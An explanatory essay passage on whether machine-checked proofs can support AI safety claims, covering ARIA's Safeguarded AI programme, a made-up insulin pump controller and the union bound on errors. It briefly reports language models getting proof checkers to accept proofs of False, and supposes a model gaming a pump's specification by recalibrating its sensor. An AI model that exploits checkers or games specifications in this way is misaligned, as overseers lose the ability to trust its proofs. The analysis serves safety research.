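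### When nobody can read the proof

Wang caught the exploit in DeepSeek's proofs because they were short enough to print in a paper. Many machine-written proofs are much longer, even for modest problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists its system's Lean solutions to problems from a student competition, and the first three are 652, 556 and 1,333 lines long.

Short proofs can also be hard for a reader to check, because Lean's stronger tactics can finish a difficult goal in one line. Rute warned that if a future exploit involved one of these tactics, a reader might be unable to tell it from automation that was working well.

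In September 2025 an AI system called Gauss produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. Rute (2025) used it in *Checking large AI generated projects* to ask how people should check such proofs. Nobody doubted the theorem, which is about a century old, and a group of Lean users planned to clean up the proof for their own project. When a machine proves an open problem, no earlier proof supports the result, and Rute expected human review to become a bottleneck.

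A longer proof doesn't require a longer statement. The statement of the strong prime number theorem needed only one definition from outside Mathlib. Rute recommends finding every definition the final theorem depends on and copying them, along with the statement, into a small separate project, much like a challenge file for Comparator. People read this project, and programs check the full proof against it.

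The automatic checks don't require anyone to understand the proof, so they work even for a million lines, given enough time and memory. They can also run in parallel, because, as Mario Carneiro explained, lean4checker and lean4lean can check each file assuming its imports are correct. Together, these checks cover the whole project if the imports are checked too, down to a library that has already passed.

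A check that skips a file can therefore accept an invalid proof. At the time, SafeVerify handled only single files and trusted their imports, so it would not have detected a false lemma that an author had put in a second file. Rute suggested also running lean4checker on the whole project.

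## How much trust does a proof-based safety claim still need?

Some AI safety researchers want to let an AI system act only after it has supplied a proof that the action is safe. People could then use systems they neither trust nor understand, as long as they could check the proofs.

### Proof as a condition for acting

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI that is more intelligent than people. They reason that checking a proof takes little compute, and that even the most intelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem. They propose extending proof-carrying code by building the check into hardware, such as graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines. Terrorists who used AI to design and spread a virus would then need a valid safety proof at every stage, from the design software to the drones.

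In 2026, people working with language models got several proof checkers to accept proofs of `False`. Nobody can prove a falsehood in a consistent logic, but hardware would have to run a particular checker, and that checker could accept an invalid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs on such hardware to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would discover an algorithm, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example of this method. An automatic tool extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add numbers, and his team proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly.

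*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. This evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

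One ranking of verifiers runs from level 0 to level 10, and only the top three levels count as strong enough. Fuzzing, the method that exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime, is at level 4 or 5. A formal proof too long for people to read is at level 9, which is accepted as sufficient because a few hundred lines of code can check the proof.

Without a world model, we can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but whether the system hurts anyone also depends on the effects of those outputs.

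### What became of ARIA's programme?

David Dalrymple set out to test these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. The resulting £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027 (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, AI models specially trained to use them, and applications. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees in the applications part (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

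ARIA abandoned the special training in November 2025, shortly before the deadline to apply for it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to the tools instead. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved the applications to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish.

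Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she also gives a political reason for the new direction. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks safety guarantees. Timely international agreement now seemed less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

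By early December 2026, ARIA was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their ambitions. One earlier team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. I know of no physical system in everyday use whose safety guarantee came from the programme.

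ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, not because its teams had failed to model the physical world, so the change doesn't show that the original plan was impossible. It did postpone a large-scale test of whether the teams could build such models. Ammann lists medical-device controllers among the possible later applications.

### An insulin pump with a proof

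People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower the glucose in their blood. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness or kill them within hours, and too little is also dangerous. Many wear a pump that receives a reading from a glucose sensor every few minutes and calculates how much insulin to deliver.

Suppose a language model writes the controller for such a pump, and Lean accepts its proof that the dose never exceeds a limit. (I have made up the pump and its numbers for illustration.) The controller measures insulin in tenths of a unit:

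```
theorem dose_limited (reading : Nat) : dose reading ≤ 20
```

Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that an insulin pump never delivers a dose above 2 units. The pump can still deliver a dose every five minutes, which adds up to 24 units an hour, roughly half of what many adults with type 1 diabetes need in a day. Insulin keeps working for several hours, so the total over that time matters more than any single dose. The proof is valid, but the statement it proves should limit that total instead of the size of each dose.

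A better controller takes earlier doses into account:

```
def dose (limit recent reading : Nat) : Nat :=
  min (suggestion reading) (min 20 (limit - recent))

theorem dose_fits (limit recent reading : Nat) :
    dose limit recent reading ≤ limit - recent
```

Here `recent` is the sum of the previous 47 doses, so together with the new dose it covers four hours. With a limit of 60, the pump can deliver at most 6 units in any four-hour period. The proof is very short, because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than either. The proof works for any function `suggestion`, even a neural network that nobody understands.

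Someone still has to make sure that `recent` is correct. If the pump loses its memory when the patient changes the battery, `recent` resets to zero and the pump can deliver another 6 units. `recent` also leaves out insulin that the patient injects by hand.

The theorem `dose_fits` holds for every sensor reading, so a faulty sensor can't make it false. But even 1 unit may be too much for someone whose glucose is already low. Suppose the manufacturer doesn't want the pump to deliver insulin when glucose is below 80 milligrams per decilitre, and assumes that the sensor is wrong by at most 15. The model then adds a rule that the pump delivers nothing if the reading is below 95, and a proof that the pump follows it.

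After a week under the skin, the sensor drifts and reads 40 too high. The patient's glucose is 60, the sensor reads 100, and the pump delivers insulin. Both theorems are still true, but the world model's assumption about the sensor is wrong.

The compiled code can also differ from the verified model while the Lean proof remains valid. Suppose a doctor lowers the limit from 60 to 50, measured in tenths of a unit, after the pump has delivered 55. In Lean, 50 − 55 is 0 for natural numbers, so the verified controller stops. If the pump instead runs a hand-written C version that stores the result as an unsigned eight-bit number, 50 − 55 becomes 251, and the program behaves as if another 25.1 units were allowed. It can deliver 2 more units now and 2 more five minutes later.

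Even if everything works as intended, none of these theorems guarantees that the patient gets enough insulin, because a pump that never delivered any would satisfy them all.

### Adding up the chances of error

For a proof to rule out a particular harm, five things have to be right: the axioms, the checker, the statement, the running program and the world model. If the harm happens anyway, at least one of them was wrong. The chance that at least one of several things is wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound:

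```
P(harm) ≤ P(axioms wrong) + P(checker wrong) + P(statement wrong)
          + P(program wrong) + P(world model wrong)
```

Here "axioms" includes the logic, and "checker" includes the software and hardware it runs on. The values in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

| What might be wrong | Chance | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 0.000001 | Less than 0.01% |
| Checker | 0.0001 | 0.2% |
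| Statement | 0.01 | 16.4% |
| Running program | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| World model | 0.05 | 81.8% |
| Sum | 0.061101 | 100% |

By these numbers, the chance of harm despite the proof is at most about 6.1 per cent. A perfect checker would lower this limit by only 0.01 percentage points, while halving the chance of an error in the world model would lower it by 2.5 percentage points.

The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. If two things are wrong at once, the sum counts that case twice, which can only make the limit too high. This is useful because errors often have a common cause. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how long insulin acts may get both the statement and the world model wrong. With these values, the chance of at least one error is 6.05 per cent if the errors are independent and 5 per cent if the other errors occur only when the world model is also wrong,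 and the limit holds in both cases.

The chance of harm may be much lower, since many errors hurt nobody. All pumps with the same software share the same statement, so 6.1 per cent doesn't mean six faulty pumps in every hundred. If the statement has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 99 per cent chance that it is right for all of 100,000 pumps and a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong for all of them.

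A safety claim also has to state the period it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a property proved to hold for n steps in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far, the property holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The pump takes 288 steps a day, so with ε = 0.0001 this lower bound is 97.2 per cent for one day but only 0.003 per cent for a year. The proof therefore offers practically no assurance over a year, although this doesn't mean that the pump will almost certainly fail in that time.

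Each value in the sum must also be the chance of an error given that an untrusted prover produced this proof and the checker accepted it. On hard problems, a checker that wrongly accepts one attempt in 10,000 can be wrong about 9 per cent of the proofs it accepts. With 0.09 in the second row, the sum rises to about 15 per cent, and a perfect checker would lower it by 9 percentage points. So the checker is a minor concern only if there is good reason to believe the small value.

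The pump's theorems are easy enough for a model to prove without exploiting the checker, but the model might exploit the specification. Suppose the manufacturer requires the sensor readings to stay in the normal range and lets the controller recalibrate the sensor. A model that tries thousands of controllers may find one that keeps the readings normal by changing the calibration. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

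### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of these proposals mostly accept that proofs work for mathematics and software. They object to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that physical and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". The more ambitious guarantees depend on that claim.

The critics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to search the design of its landing computer for errors. This didn't prove that the spacecraft would land safely, and nobody claimed that it did. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. The critics also cite self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily on their safety and use formal methods for parts of it, but no company has proved that its cars won't crash.

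Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a system that checks, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. This requires predicting what new sequences do inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. The human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker compared the necessary progress to a thousand years of microbiology and said that about 40 per cent of human RNA is still unknown.

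Perfect laws of nature wouldn't be enough either, because a prediction also needs accurate data about the present. The pump would need data on what the patient has eaten, how much they are about to exercise and whether they are coming down with an infection. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, noting that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic to people.

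Anyone relying on a proof must also trust that it applies to the machine they are using. A manufacturer may prove a design correct and then build it with a defective part. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine. Ammann treats this as an open problem, and people in her programme are looking for ways to show that a certificate belongs to a particular system.

Other objections seem weaker to me. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. But a revision is unlikely to change how an insulin pump works, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI systems operate. The paper also includes the intuition that proving anything interesting about extremely complex systems is probably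 impossible. That may be true of systems designed without a proof in mind, but the developers of seL4 and CompCert planned for proof from the start and proved a great deal about an operating-system kernel and a compiler.

### What the proposals' supporters reply

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can test the assumption that the sensor is wrong by at most 15, and a regulator can reject it, though an explicit assumption can still be false.

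They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I find this less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't inspect.

A more practical reply is to prove narrower properties. It is unrealistic to prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful, but one could prove that its software refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. That proof needs no biology beyond the list, though an attacker could still look for a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

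Designers can also respond by making the world model deliberately pessimistic. If they assume that the pump's sensor may be wrong by 40, the pump has to stop at readings below 120 instead of 95, and the drift in the example does no harm. But some patients then get no insulin when they need it.

Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behaviour similarly, by proving the property for a range of things a person might do. This works only if the range is limited. If the model allows any amount of exercise and any number of skipped meals, no dose of insulin is safe, so only a pump that never delivers insulin would pass.

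Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the world model while the system runs, and handing control to a simpler backup if there are signs that the model is wrong. They note that switching the system off isn't always safe, for example when it is controlling a moving car.

The pump could prompt the user for a finger-prick blood test every 12 hours and compare the result with the sensor reading. If the two differed by more than 15, the pump would stop using the sensor and deliver a low, constant dose that a doctor had set in advance. This wouldn't prevent sensor drift, but it would usually reveal it within 12 hours. A monitor that relied on the same sensor as the controller might never detect the drift.

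Finally, people can review the specification. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. Her programme therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, hidden assumptions and counterexamples. A diabetes nurse who can't read Lean would immediately object to an example in which the pump delivers 24 units in an hour. But the nurse might not think of the battery, and most misformalizations are harder to spot than the dosing error.

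### Which claims can a proof support?

Both sides have a good case, but for different claims:

| Claim | What someone has to model | Who has the better case |
|---|---|---|
| The controller never orders more than the remaining allowance | The program | Supporters |
| The pump delivers no more than the controller orders | Motor, tubing and wear | Supporters, if tests back the assumptions |
| The patient's glucose never falls too low | Body, food, exercise and sensor | Critics |
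| A DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list | The program and its inputs | Supporters |
| A DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful | Much of biology | Critics |
| A chatbot never misleads anyone | Its readers and what they do next | Critics |

The supporters' case is strongest where the specification concerns a program's outputs. In the US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS project, software built from verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Such guarantees are becoming more valuable as AI systems get better at finding security holes. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects points out that defenders have to secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one working chain of flaws. A proof suits this problem because it covers every input.

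The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that this is no substitute for making AI systems themselves safe. A general-purpose assistant can do harm with advice, persuasion or plans, and nobody has a specification of acceptable advice that a program could check. The talk also doubts that companies could compete if they gave up such assistants and built only verified tools.

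In his talk, Tegmark called for a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, and compared it to the ban on selling drugs without evidence of their safety. The comparison is good, but it favours the critics. Drug companies can't prove from chemistry that a medicine is safe, so regulators rely on trials and reports from patients. A regulator could accept a proof that the insulin pump's software respects its limit, but would need clinical evidence before accepting that the pump prevents dangerously low glucose.
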